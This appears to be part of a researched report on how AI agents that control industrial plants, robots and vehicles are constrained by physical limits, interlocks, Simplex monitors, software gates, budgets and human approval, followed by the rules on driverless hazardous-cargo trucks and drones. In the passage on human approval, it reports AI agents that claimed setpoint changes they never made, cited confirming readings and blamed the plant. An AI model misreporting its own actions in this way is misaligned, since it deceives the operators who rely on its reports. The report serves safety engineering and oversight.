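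The obvious drawback is that the agent can't do the work itself. This may be a smaller loss than it seems, because the evidence for agents is strongest in reading and diagnosing. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that look things up and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations.

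### Physical limits

If the agent must have the actuator, the next best option is equipment that cannot do much harm. A smaller tank holds less to spill. A metal plate with a small hole restricts the flow through a pipe even when the valve is wide open, and halving the hole's width cuts the flow to about a quarter. A relief valve opens when the pressure inside the vessel overcomes the spring holding it shut. These limits are physical, so the agent cannot change them by sending a command.

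Physical limits can still fail. Corrosion can jam a relief valve, and a valve that engineers sized for a slow rise in pressure may be too small for a runaway reaction. A relief valve also has to discharge somewhere safe, since venting a toxic gas into the yard endangers the neighbours even though it saves the vessel. A small tank limits the harm only until something refills it.

Robots that work beside people have similar limits. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives the maximum force such a robot may apply to each part of the body. Here are three of its entries, in newtons (10 newtons is about the weight of one kilogram).

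| Body part | While pressing or trapping | In a brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Hand or finger | 140 | 280 |
| Face | 65 | No impact allowed |

Engineers convert the force into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. If F is the permitted impact force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the masses of the robot and the person, the highest safe speed is

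v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(person)

For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. If the moving part of the arm has an effective mass of 15 kilograms, μ is about 10.9 kilograms and the arm may move at up to 0.54 metres per second, roughly half walking pace. If the arm picks up a 10-kilogram load, the limit drops to 0.45 metres per second.

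Most such robots enforce these limits with a separate safety function rather than with weak motors alone. This function monitors force and speed and stops the arm, whatever the task program commands. An agent can then safely write the task program, as long as it does not have the password for the safety settings. The figures assume blunt contact. A robot holding a scalpel can badly injure someone with a few newtons, so whoever lets an agent choose the robot's tools must recheck the limit for each tool.

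### Interlocks and separate safety controllers

An interlock needs a sensor, some logic and a device that acts, such as a valve or a power switch. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of a light curtain, a row of light beams in front of a machine. If someone's arm breaks a beam, the machine's speed has to be zero. An interlock can cut the motor's power directly, so it can stop the machine whether the command to run came from an agent, a person or a software fault.

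The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, is the standard example of the danger of relying on the main software to enforce a limit. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, and between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Investigators later found one of the same software faults in an earlier model, where the interlocks had kept it from hurting anyone.

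Large chemical plants put their interlocks in a separate safety controller, with its own sensors, wiring and valves. The controller usually acts by removing power. Electricity or compressed air holds the feed valve open against a spring, so a cut cable closes the valve just as a command would. The system meets the third condition because its most common failures have the same effect as a command to stop.

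Interlocks fail when a sensor drifts, a valve sticks, or a technician bypasses one for maintenance and forgets to restore it. A networked safety controller may also fail the first condition. In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. The controllers detected an inconsistency and safely shut the plant down, but the intruders should never have been able to reach them. An agent with access to the same network might also be able to reach them. The safest arrangement is to require someone to turn a physical key at the controller before anyone can change its program, and to remove the key after each change.

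### A simple controller that can take over

An interlock usually just stops something, whereas the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, keeps the machine running under a different controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The AI runs the machine as long as the safe controller could still recover the machine from danger. The monitor switches to the safe controller just before recovery would become impossible.

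Suppose an AI system drives a warehouse cart at 2 metres per second towards a wall. The brakes slow the cart by 1 metre per second every second, and the monitor takes half a second to react. The cart needs

2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 3 metres

to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over at least 3 metres from the wall. It does not need to understand why the AI is driving at the wall, or predict what the AI will do next.

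The calculation is much harder for a machine with dozens of interacting variables. Engineers have to prove which conditions the safe controller can recover from, and they usually can't prove it for all of them. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) identify this as the main drawback of Simplex. If engineers can prove only that the cart will stop from 6 metres away, the monitor must switch 3 metres sooner than necessary, and the AI controls the cart for less of the time. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by recalculating the provable region while a mobile robot runs and by choosing among several safe controllers. An alternative is a safety filter, which adjusts each command instead of switching controllers, but filters can make a machine chatter, which means it switches rapidly between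 corrections.

Simplex also depends on the safe controller being different from the AI, because a copy of the model would share its faults. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), using a different algorithm or type of sensor makes a shared failure less likely. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for using AI agents in critical engineering work, reports that using different designs is also the established defence against shared software faults in nuclear plants' digital controls.

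### Software gates that check each command

A gate is a program between the agent and the equipment that accepts or refuses each command. A company can add one cheaply, without rebuilding the equipment. It is weaker than an interlock because it usually runs on an ordinary computer and checks only the agent's commands, while the harm depends on what the equipment does.

A gate has to account for the machine's current condition. The same command to turn on a heater is safe when a tank is at 40 °C and dangerous when it is at 92 °C. Taukoor and colleagues tested four fairly small language models as gates, using 15 commands that were each safe in one condition and unsafe in another. A model scored a point only if it classified both cases correctly.

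| What the gate received | Pairs judged correctly, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The command alone | 0 or 1 |
| The command and the safety rules | 0 or 1 |
| The command, the rules and the machine's condition | 13, 11, 4 and 0, depending on the model |
| The same information, with an ordinary program applying the rules | 15 |

No future model will improve much on the first two rows, because a gate that gives the same answer to two cases that look identical must get one of them wrong. A stronger model might well match the program in the third row. The program's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the same rules defined the right answers and nobody carried out any of the commands on a machine. Still, where engineers can write the rules down, they have little reason to ask a language model to apply them. A machine with no gate at all is more worrying. Taukoor and colleagues mention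 a working spray-coating machine whose settings a language model can change without a safety check.

Some gates predict what a command would do. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, used one to check an agent that set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. The gate copied the column's state, simulated the next 30 minutes, and refused any command that broke one of nine limits in the simulation. In the main test, the gate intervened 590 times, and in 318 of those cases it replaced a bad target with the correct one.

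However, 534 of the 590 involved the same poorly placed limit. The column's normal purity target and the gate's upper limit were both 99 percent, so tiny, harmless overshoots counted as violations. Under one set of operating conditions, the gate refused the first command in all 50 runs, and the column never started. Operators will want to switch off a gate like that. Rosenthal recommends setting the target slightly inside the limit, by a margin based on how far the column normally overshoots.

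### One bad command in a chemical reactor

In an example with invented figures, a reactor normally runs at 150 °C, and an AI agent proposes setpoints for its temperature and feed rate. A gate accepts only temperatures from 140 to 160 °C and feed rates from 80 to 120 percent of normal. An ordinary controller then moves the valves to reach the setpoints. Separately, a safety system with its own thermometer cuts off the feed and fully opens the coolant valve if the reactor reaches 175 °C.

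One night the agent reads a recipe in Fahrenheit and asks for 302 °C instead of 150.

1. The gate finds that 302 is outside its range. It refuses the command, records it and leaves the setpoint at 150. Nothing in the reactor changes.
2. Suppose that a technician has left the gate in test mode, so the command goes through. The ordinary controller reduces the coolant, and the reactor heats up.
3. At 175 °C, the safety system trips the plant. The company loses a batch and a night's production.
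4. If the safety system fails too, the pressure rises until the relief valve opens and empties the reactor into a catch tank.

The safety system responds to the temperature, not the agent's commands, so it works just as well when a stuck valve or a person's typing mistake causes the overheating. But suppose the company had saved money by having the ordinary controller and the safety system share one thermometer, and it stuck at 149 °C. Even without a bad command from the agent, the controller would keep adding heat to gain the last degree, the safety system would not respond, and only the relief valve would be left as protection.

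### Allowed commands that add up to harm

The gate is less useful against a series of commands that are each within its range. Suppose the reaction's heat output doubles with every 10 °C and rises in proportion to the feed rate f. Compared with normal operation, the heat output at temperature T is

f × 2^((T − 150)/10)

and the cooling system can remove at most 1.8 times the normal amount.

| Setpoints | Heat output | Can the cooling cope? |
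|---|---|---|
| 158 °C, normal feed | 1.74 | Yes |
| 150 °C, 120 percent feed | 1.20 | Yes |
| 158 °C, 120 percent feed | 2.09 | No |

The agent raises the temperature at midnight and the feed at one o'clock. The gate accepts both changes because 158 and 120 are each allowed on their own. The reactor then produces more heat than the plant can remove, so it gets hotter and produces still more heat. The safety system trips the plant at 175 °C. A better gate would apply the formula itself and refuse the second command, but it would catch only the combinations that engineers had thought of.

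*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested language models as supervisors of a standard simulated chemical plant, in which several vessels feed material back to one another. The models could change setpoints, switch on extra control loops or start approved procedures, but could not move valves directly. A gate checked each action against fixed limits and, for most kinds of action, simulated the next six hours.

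In one run, the mix of raw materials varied slightly, and the plant would have stayed stable without intervention. The model GLM-5.2 mistook this for a complicated fault and took five actions over five and a half hours, including a 25 percent cut in production. Each action was acceptable alone, but together they caused slow swings in the amount of liquid downstream. Almost seven hours after the last action, one vessel ran so low that an interlock shut the plant down. The gate had checked each action separately, and only for its effects over the next six hours.

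Interlocks ended three of Alhazmi's 156 runs with language models. The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where the right decision was to do nothing. Removing the gate made no difference to whether the best-performing setup kept the plant running, so the experiment provides little evidence that this gate helps. The gate and the models also relied on the same simulator. It matched the plant exactly in this experiment, but a simulator of a real plant might leave out, for example, a half-blocked cooling pipe. If that omission led the agent to make a mistake, the gate would approve it.

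A budget is a simpler defence against accumulation because it caps the total change an agent can make, or how fast it can make it. Joo and Kim used several on their air-handling plant: limits on each step, on the change per hour and on the cumulative change, plus a waiting time between changes. Over 14 runs, agents sent 61 commands to the checking software, which rejected 25.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
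|---|---|
| The agent was not allowed to change that setpoint | 15 |
| The cumulative change was too large | 9 |
| The single step was too large | 1 |

Only one of the 25 would have failed a check on the size of individual steps. The agents brought the temperature or humidity to the requested level in 12 of the 14 runs, so they were still useful under the limits. But the runs used only one test plant, with one adjustable setpoint per run, and the worst likely outcome was a spoiled experiment.

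Budgets also have weaknesses. If an hourly limit of 5 °C resets on the hour, an agent can add 5 °C at 12:59 and another 5 °C at 1:00. A rolling limit, which counts the previous 60 minutes, prevents this. Two agents with separate budgets can together make twice the intended change, so agents that control the same equipment should share one budget. A budget on temperature alone would not have prevented the reactor from overheating, because the temperature and feed changes were both modest.

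It also matters which target a limit is measured from. In some of Rosenthal's runs, the agent responded to a disturbance by treating the column's declining purity as the new target, which it lowered a little every five minutes. The gate accepted the first steps because nothing would go wrong within 30 minutes. When it started to refuse them, it reverted to the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted. This cut the accumulated error in the worst runs by about 93 percent, but the column did not return to its proper purity within the hour. A cap on the total distance from the original target would have stopped the drift earlier. Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions stopped it entirely in the runs that tested this. That is a good reason to write clear instructions, but they do not enforce a limit.

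### Human approval

Asking a person to approve each command is popular because it needs no engineering, but it is the weakest of these methods. The agent writes the explanation that the operator reads, and both may be looking at the same faulty display. Approval fails safely only if the system treats silence as a refusal. Otherwise, commands go ahead whenever the operator is away.

People are poor at catching rare mistakes by a system that is usually right. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers performed simulated flying tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, whether high or low, the volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 80 percent. Volunteers who had nothing else to do caught nearly all the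 missed faults.

Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching for tools in images like those from baggage scanners missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's errors. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80 percent and 20 percent correctly.

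None of these people was approving commands from an AI agent at a plant, so the figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that the usual assumption in plant safety, that an operator fails 1 time in 10, is too optimistic for someone who approves commands all night. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes a night and one in 1,000 is dangerous, so that a dangerous change comes up every five nights on average. An operator who misses 30 percent of dangerous changes will approve one about every 17 nights.

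The agent's own reports can make this worse. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, agents reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent issued no commands for over three hours but described five changes, and for four of them it gave readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. It noticed twice that the setpoint hadn't moved, and both times it blamed the plant. An approver therefore needs readings that come directly from the instruments.

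Approval works better when the operator has fewer changes to review. If a gate handles 195 of the 200 changes and sends only the five unusual ones to the operator, the operator can spend several minutes on each. The company can also occasionally insert a fake bad command and record how many the operator catches, so that it can use its own measured rate instead of a figure borrowed from elsewhere.

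### Should language models run industrial plants yet?

On 3 December 2025, CISA published guidance with partners that include the FBI, the National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from six other countries. The guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, because they can be unreliable and invent information. It advises plants to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and to have a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's performance drops below a set threshold.

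The guidance warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, that false alarms wear people out, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. But it is voluntary, and it gives no measurements of how well people catch an AI system's errors.

CISA also tells plants to ask whether an established technology would be sufficient. In Alhazmi's simulations, a conventional control system, fully switched on and tuned for that plant, avoided every shutdown in the main test and never intervened needlessly. Output was 6 to 12 percent lower under the language models. Their advantage was in diagnosing faults, which they did far better than a simple table of rules, and an agent can do that without controlling anything.

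Slow decisions are another obstacle. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had language models control two small heaters on a laboratory bench. Each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, while the heaters kept running. With GPT-3.5 controlling the heaters, the average temperature error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a conventional controller. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that such slow, simple equipment does not represent an industrial plant. Today's models are far more capable, but a reaction that can run away in seconds still needs a fast conventional controller, with the agent at most adjusting its setpoints.

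### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these limits end in some kind of stop, and engineers have to decide what a safe stop is for each device. If the reactor loses power, the feed valve should spring shut and the coolant valve should spring open. If both closed, a power cut would cut off cooling to a reactor full of hot chemicals. A watchdog timer can also hand control to the conventional system if the agent sends no signal for, say, ten seconds.

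Some machines have no safe stopped state. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a patient on a ventilator may die if it switches off. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6 percent of its full heat just after it shuts down, and must be cooled for days. Even a robot arm may trap someone if it halts while pressing them against a table. An emergency shutdown also puts sudden strain on equipment, as Alhazmi notes, so a gate that shuts down a plant over every doubtful command could make the plant more dangerous.

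When the limit takes effect, these machines have to switch to another way of operating. One option, which engineers call safe parking, is to move a plant to a mild condition that it can hold, such as low production at reduced pressure. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), agents propose ways to recover from a fault, a program checks each plan against the plant's interlocks and operating limits, and a broadly similar safety fallback takes over if no plan passes.

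Handing control to a person is slower. In a small trial by Alhazmi, a gate that blocked unnecessary actions cut the share of time the plant ran without an operator from 100 to 41 percent. That would defeat the purpose of leaving a reactor unattended overnight. If the nearest operator lives 40 minutes away, the fallback has to keep the reactor safe for at least that long without the agent. A reactor that needs 50 litres of cooling water a minute would need at least 2,000 litres in reserve, in a tank high enough to drain without a pump.

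## What may driverless vehicles with hazardous cargo do today?

Like a reactor that runs unattended, a driverless fuel tanker that has overturned on a motorway needs a fallback that works until someone arrives to deal with it. But the tanker already has people in other cars beside it.

In the United States, the rules for driverless vehicles with hazardous cargo depend on the regulator. California lets companies test and deploy driverless heavy trucks, but the trucks may not carry bulk liquids or hazardous materials of a type or quantity that requires warning signs on the vehicle under federal rules. No federal rule appears to ban driverless trucks from carrying such materials outright, but many federal rules impose duties written for a human driver. Some drone operators already deliver small quantities of hazardous goods under federal authorisations that list what each operator may carry.

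### Heavier trucks, but not more dangerous loads

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted its ban on autonomous vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The ban had covered most freight trucks. A manufacturer must now test with a safety driver in the cab and then without one before applying to operate commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy trucks must cover 500,000 miles in each testing phase, ten times as many as cars.

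The adopted rules in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* let a company count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states toward each phase, if it supplies the same reports on them. Twenty trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year could finish both phases in six months. A million miles is far too few to prove that a truck kills no more people than the average human-driven one, so the DMV also wants other evidence.

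The manufacturer must submit a safety case that covers, among other things, cybersecurity, the safety of the AI and the communication delay between the truck and its remote assistants. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The manufacturer also reports miles driven, collisions, hard braking, system failures and every time a truck stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue. It must certify that the truck cannot drive itself outside the area and conditions it was designed for. Heavy trucks must keep to specified routes and avoid local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless those roads are on a direct route between depots or similar sites.

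A company cannot add hazardous cargo, however much of this evidence it has. Section 227.26 of the adopted testing rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, lists vehicles that the DMV will not approve for testing or deployment. These include vehicles described in section 27903 of the state's Vehicle Code, which deals with placards, and bulk-liquid trucks whose drivers need a tank endorsement on their licences. The trade magazine CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* also reports that the rules prohibit placarded hazardous materials.

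The exclusion also applies to testing, so a company can't use the driving system on a placarded load even with a trained driver behind the wheel, ready to take over.

*Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV's marked-up draft of its revised rules, crosses out the weight limit but keeps a reworded exclusion for dangerous cargo. A company can therefore earn permission to run a heavier truck with evidence of safe driving, but not permission to carry a more dangerous load. Of these rules, the exclusion comes closest to a consequence ceiling, because it depends on what the truck carries, regardless of how well it drives.

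### Where California draws the line

Placards make a convenient threshold because shippers already have to work out whether a load needs them. Federal rules divide hazardous materials into two tables. Table 1 lists the most dangerous, such as chlorine, and a truck carrying any amount of them needs placards. Table 2 includes petrol and most corrosives. A load of these in drums, cans or other small containers needs placards only when it reaches 1,001 pounds (about 454 kilograms).

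California's exclusion would therefore stop a driverless truck carrying 1,001 pounds of petrol in cans, but not one carrying 1,000 pounds, although the worst accidents they could cause would be almost identical. Any threshold has this problem. A graded rule could reduce it by requiring more evidence as the load grew, but the DMV would then have to decide how much more evidence to require for each increase in load.

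Limits based on placards may miss some harmful loads. Federal rules require no placard for lithium batteries on domestic trips, regardless of quantity. In July 2024, a truck carrying lithium-ion batteries overturned and burned near Baker, California, closing part of Interstate 15 for most of two days.

The rule on bulk liquids has the opposite fault. Drivers need a tank endorsement to haul milk or water in large tanks, because liquid surges back and forth in a partly filled tank and can tip the truck over. That is a good reason to test tankers separately, but the exclusion also rules out the obvious test, which is to fill a tanker with water and run it with a safety driver in the cab. California offers no permit to do this on public roads, so a company would have to use a private track or go to another state. Its million miles with boxed freight would be little evidence of how the system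 handles surging liquid.

The exclusion is also hard to build into the vehicle. A truck can be programmed to stay on its approved routes, but it cannot detect what is in the trailer. The driving software could check the electronic cargo list and prevent the truck from starting if anything on it needs a placard. That would catch a dispatcher's honest mistake, but not a shipper who labels drums of solvent as paint brushes.

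### Federal duties written for a driver

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, writes the federal rules on hazardous cargo. On 4 December 2025 it published an advance notice, *Hazardous Materials* (2025), to ask how it should revise those rules for highly automated trucks, trains, ships and aircraft. An advance notice comes before a proposed rule and does not change existing rules.

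Many existing duties assume that a person travels with the cargo or meets it on arrival:

- A truck driver must keep the shipping paper, which lists the hazardous materials and their quantities, where the authorities can readily find it after an accident. A railway must give the train's crew a printed list of its cars.
- Emergency instructions must accompany most shipments. Fire crews and police train to look for them.
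- After a flight, somebody must inspect packages for leaks. This is impractical when a drone leaves a parcel at a private house.
- After certain accidents, the carrier must telephone the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills.
- Employees who handle hazardous materials need training. PHMSA asks what should replace it when software does their job, and suggests some form of certification.

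Placards are less of a problem on trucks because a person can attach them before departure. If a drone carries its parcel outside its body, weather may damage the labels. Lion Technology, which trains hazardous-materials workers, adds in *Do Dangerous Goods Belong on Driverless Vehicles* that drivers must stay with some high-hazard cargo at certain times to protect it.

A company that cannot meet a requirement can apply for a special permit, which exempts it from specified rules. By November 2025, PHMSA had received two applications involving highly automated transport. Both were for drones delivering consumer products, and neither came from a truck company.

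The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, is still considering whether to restrict or prohibit hazardous cargo in fully automated trucks. It first asked the public in 2019, and most of those who answered the question favoured restrictions. PHMSA has since asked whether particular materials or amounts should be banned from automated vehicles. It also noted that its restrictions usually depend on the mode of transport and the packaging, rather than on the type of vehicle within a mode. A ban that applied only to driverless trucks would depart from that practice.

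The U.S. Department of Transportation's national strategy, *America Leads* (2026), did not settle the matter when it appeared on 3 September. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) describes it as a road map that creates no binding obligations. PHMSA had not moved beyond its advance notice. The department also planned a framework for how emergency crews should deal with automated trucks, which would be useful whatever the trucks carry.

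FMCSA was drafting rules on the operation, inspection, repair and maintenance of automated trucks, according to *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). In late October, USDOT was still working on its update, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). If a final federal rule allowed driverless trucks to carry placarded cargo, companies might challenge California's exclusion in court, because federal law on hazardous materials can override conflicting state rules.

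### What the states, the fire fighters and the carriers want

Ten attorneys general, from nine states and the District of Columbia, answered PHMSA on 4 March 2026 in *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Hazardous Materials* (2026). They consider it premature to write rules for hazardous cargo before automated vehicles have proved reliable with ordinary cargo. They want that proof separately for each mode of transport, so a good record for delivery drones would not count for freight trains. They argue that rules written now would miss the lessons of ordinary operation and that PHMSA would have to rewrite them. If PHMSA goes ahead, they want it to set up a working group with front-line emergency crews, and not to rely on trade associations to speak for those crews.

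The attorneys general cite the derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023 to show how much harm an accident with hazardous cargo can do. The train had 20 cars carrying hazardous materials, including vinyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas. Some cars caught fire, and others leaked into a ditch that drained towards the Ohio River. Officials evacuated about 2,000 residents within a mile and later widened the zone so that they could vent and burn what remained in several tank cars. Clean-up crews removed more than 165,000 tons of solid waste and 35 million gallons of wastewater.

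The accident is good evidence of how much harm a single load can do, but it doesn't show that automation would make things worse. The train had a human crew on board, and a failed wheel bearing caused the derailment. An automated train with the same bearing could have derailed too.

The International Association of Fire Fighters, a union, took a stricter position in 2018, when PHMSA first asked about automated vehicles. According to PHMSA's summary of its comments, the union would never allow highly automated vehicles to carry Table 1 or Table 2 materials in loads that require placards. But the attorneys general quote the same letter as saying that automated vehicles might carry hazardous materials after "a strong record" with other cargo. The two statements are consistent if a strong record would allow only loads too small to require placards. California has set a similar limit, but it allows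 the small loads without first requiring a strong record.

The union also asked for pre-approved routes that keep dangerous cargo away from the public. PHMSA replied that routing is generally a matter for FMCSA and the states.

National Tank Truck Carriers, a trade association, wants rules that are "operator-neutral". Under its proposal, PHMSA and FMCSA would keep the current requirements for human drivers where feasible and add performance standards that hold automated vehicles to the same level of safety. Any system that met those standards could carry hazardous cargo.

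Holding human and machine drivers to an equal standard is fair in principle but difficult to apply, because regulators don't measure the safety of each human driver. They require new tanker drivers to pass tests and background checks, then assume they will drive roughly like the many people who passed before. A machine could easily pass the written test, but the result would prove much less, because the machine's mistakes may be unlike a person's and a software update can change them overnight. An equal standard would have to rest on results, such as spills per million miles, and serious spills are so rare that measuring their rate would take a long time.

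### Should the safer driver carry the riskier load?

The case against California's exclusion is that if driverless trucks crash less often than human drivers, society gains most by giving them the most dangerous cargo, since each crash they avoid would have done more harm. The exclusion would instead limit them to safer loads, such as potatoes, and leave chlorine to human drivers, who may be tired.

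The reasoning is valid if crashes are equally harmful whoever drives. More generally, suppose human drivers have serious spills at a rate r(h), with average harm S(h), and machines have them at a rate r(m), with average harm S(m). The machine is the better choice when

r(m) × S(m) < r(h) × S(h)

In an invented example, a human driver has a serious spill once in 10 million miles, and a driverless vehicle once in 20 million. When someone is present to raise the alarm, each spill kills one person on average.

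| Who drives | Deaths per spill | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 | 10 |
| A machine, equally good after the crash | 1 | 5 |
| A machine, somewhat worse after the crash | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| A machine, much worse after the crash | 2.5 | 12.5 |

If a driverless vehicle halves the number of spills, each spill can do up to twice as much harm on average without increasing the total. A spill could also do less harm than it would with a human driver, because the driver is often the person closest to the fire, and a driverless vehicle has no one in the cab to be killed.

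The argument's first premise is its weakest. A million test miles are too few to show whether a driverless truck's rate of serious spills is half the human rate or ten times as high. More dangerous cargo increases both the benefit if the truck is safer than a human driver and the harm if it is less safe. Starting with ordinary freight, as the attorneys general propose, lets companies find out while risking less harm. But if driverless trucks are in fact safer, the delay means human drivers will go on having spills that the trucks would have prevented.

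But a record with ordinary freight provides evidence only about how often trucks crash, not about what happens after a tank splits open and releases toxic gas. Companies and fire departments would have to rehearse their response to such a leak separately, using tanks of water or harmless gas. A regulator could require these drills before allowing the first placarded load.

### What a driver does after a crash

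According to Lion Technology, a driver whose cargo leaks is supposed to take the emergency information and get clear of the danger. The attorneys general add that people at the scene give emergency crews details that shipping papers don't contain, such as which way the wind is blowing and whether water is nearby. Some of these tasks would be easier to automate than others.

| What a driver can do | What a driverless truck would need |
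|---|---|
| Hand over the shipping paper | A cargo list that goes to emergency crews automatically |
| Report the wind and nearby streams | Weather data and a map |
| Describe what is leaking, and from where | Cameras and gas sensors that survive the crash |
| Shut a valve | A valve that closes by itself on impact |
| Stop traffic and keep bystanders away | Lights, a loudspeaker and a remote operator, until police arrive |
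| Help someone out of a burning car | No obvious substitute |

The paperwork is the easiest part. The Association of American Railroads told PHMSA that crews could get cargo information through applications such as AskRail, and that an automated system could notify everyone at once of an accident, its location and the cargo involved. The U.S. Department of Transportation has separately proposed letting domestic carriers keep emergency instructions electronically instead of on paper.

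An automatic message might well be more reliable than a driver, because the worst crashes may leave the driver unconscious or dead and burn the shipping papers in the cab. Information can also arrive late when there is a crew. The National Transportation Safety Board found that, at East Palestine, the railway was slow to send emergency responders the list of what the train was carrying, which increased their exposure. However, an automatic message needs a mobile signal and a transmitter that survives the impact, and many fuel routes run through places with no signal and no house nearby.

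California already requires some of this from trucks with ordinary cargo. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local officials can close an area to autonomous vehicles, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Near a chlorine leak, an order that reaches every truck at once could work better than a police officer directing drivers by hand. But a truck that has crashed cannot leave, and a remote assistant relying only on its cameras may not know that gas is drifting towards a school behind it.

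The driver's physical jobs have no good replacement yet. It is uncertain how much these jobs matter, since drivers should be moving away from a serious leak. PHMSA gives no estimate of how much harm drivers prevent after a crash. Researchers could look for one in investigators' reports on past tanker accidents, by counting how often the driver was able to act and how often that helped.

### Drones that carry hazardous parcels

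Drones are further ahead, though they carry much smaller loads. A company that delivers parcels by drone beyond the pilot's sight needs an air carrier certificate from the FAA under Part 135 of its rules. To carry hazardous materials, it also needs Operations Specification A055, an authorisation that names the materials it may transport.

PHMSA explains that to get one, the company needs a hazardous-materials manual accepted by the FAA and a training programme approved by the FAA. It must also have a system for managing safety risks. Even companies that choose not to carry hazardous goods need procedures and trained staff to reject them, because customers may send a parcel without declaring what is inside. In a 2025 comment to the FAA, which the attorneys general cite, Amazon's drone service said that it may carry items classed as hazardous, including those with lithium batteries.

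California allows a driverless truck to carry any freight that is not on its list of exclusions, whereas the FAA's authorisation allows a drone to carry only the hazardous materials it lists. The FAA's approach is safer when a regulator has overlooked a material, because a drone may not carry an unlisted hazardous material. But it takes more work, because the FAA has to deal with each operator separately.

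In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, Part 108, that would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. Operators that deliver hazardous parcels would still need an accepted manual, approved training and a risk assessment acceptable to the agency. Part 108 was still a proposal when PHMSA published its notice that December. *Federal Regulatory Developments in Automated Transport of Hazardous Materials*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, presents PHMSA's notice as extending the same effort to trucks, trains and ships.

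Taking people off an aircraft removes some hazards. For example, airlines may carry only limited amounts of dry ice, partly because the gas it gives off could suffocate the crew. A drone has no crew, so PHMSA asks whether its quantity limits should be higher or lower than for other aircraft. Permissions based on consequences should work this way, with higher limits where there is nobody to hurt.

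Drones also add hazards that the old rules were not written to address. Some release parcels in mid-air, and a fault could drop one from as high as 400 feet. For a box containing one phone, the fall may be more dangerous than the battery. A two-kilogram box dropped from that height would probably land with a few hundred joules of energy, far above the FAA's limit of about 15 joules for drones flying over people, though a soft parcel would do less harm than a rigid object. In 2025, PHMSA sought a contractor to study whether existing packaging is good enough for drones, including in such a fall.

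### Insurance that rises with the cargo

Federal law (49 CFR 387.9) already sets minimum liability insurance for trucking companies that cross state lines, and the minimum is higher when their larger trucks carry dangerous cargo.

| Cargo | Minimum cover |
|---|---|
| Ordinary freight, carried for hire | $750,000 |
| Petrol and most other hazardous materials | $1 million |
| The most dangerous loads, such as propane or explosives in bulk | $5 million |

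California instead requires $5 million in coverage from every manufacturer that tests autonomous vehicles, whatever they carry. A driverless test truck full of potatoes therefore needs as much coverage as an ordinary truck full of propane. This makes some sense for a new technology, because the DMV knows less about the chance of a crash and so requires more protection.

Federal insurance minimums rise far less from one cargo to another than the possible harm does. A petrol tanker needs only a third more cover than a truck of furniture, although its worst accident could kill many more people. The minimums also date from the 1980s, and prices have roughly tripled since then. At the $3 million per casualty that the FAA used for rocket launches, a tanker accident that killed 20 people would cost $60 million, or 60 times the required cover. A small haulier would go bankrupt long before paying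 that much, leaving the victims with most of the loss.

Higher minimums would give companies a stronger reason to be careful, and insurers a reason to examine the driving software before covering it. But insurers would have as little evidence as the DMV, and might charge so much that no company could afford to send out a driverless tanker.

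## How are AI systems limited in laboratories?

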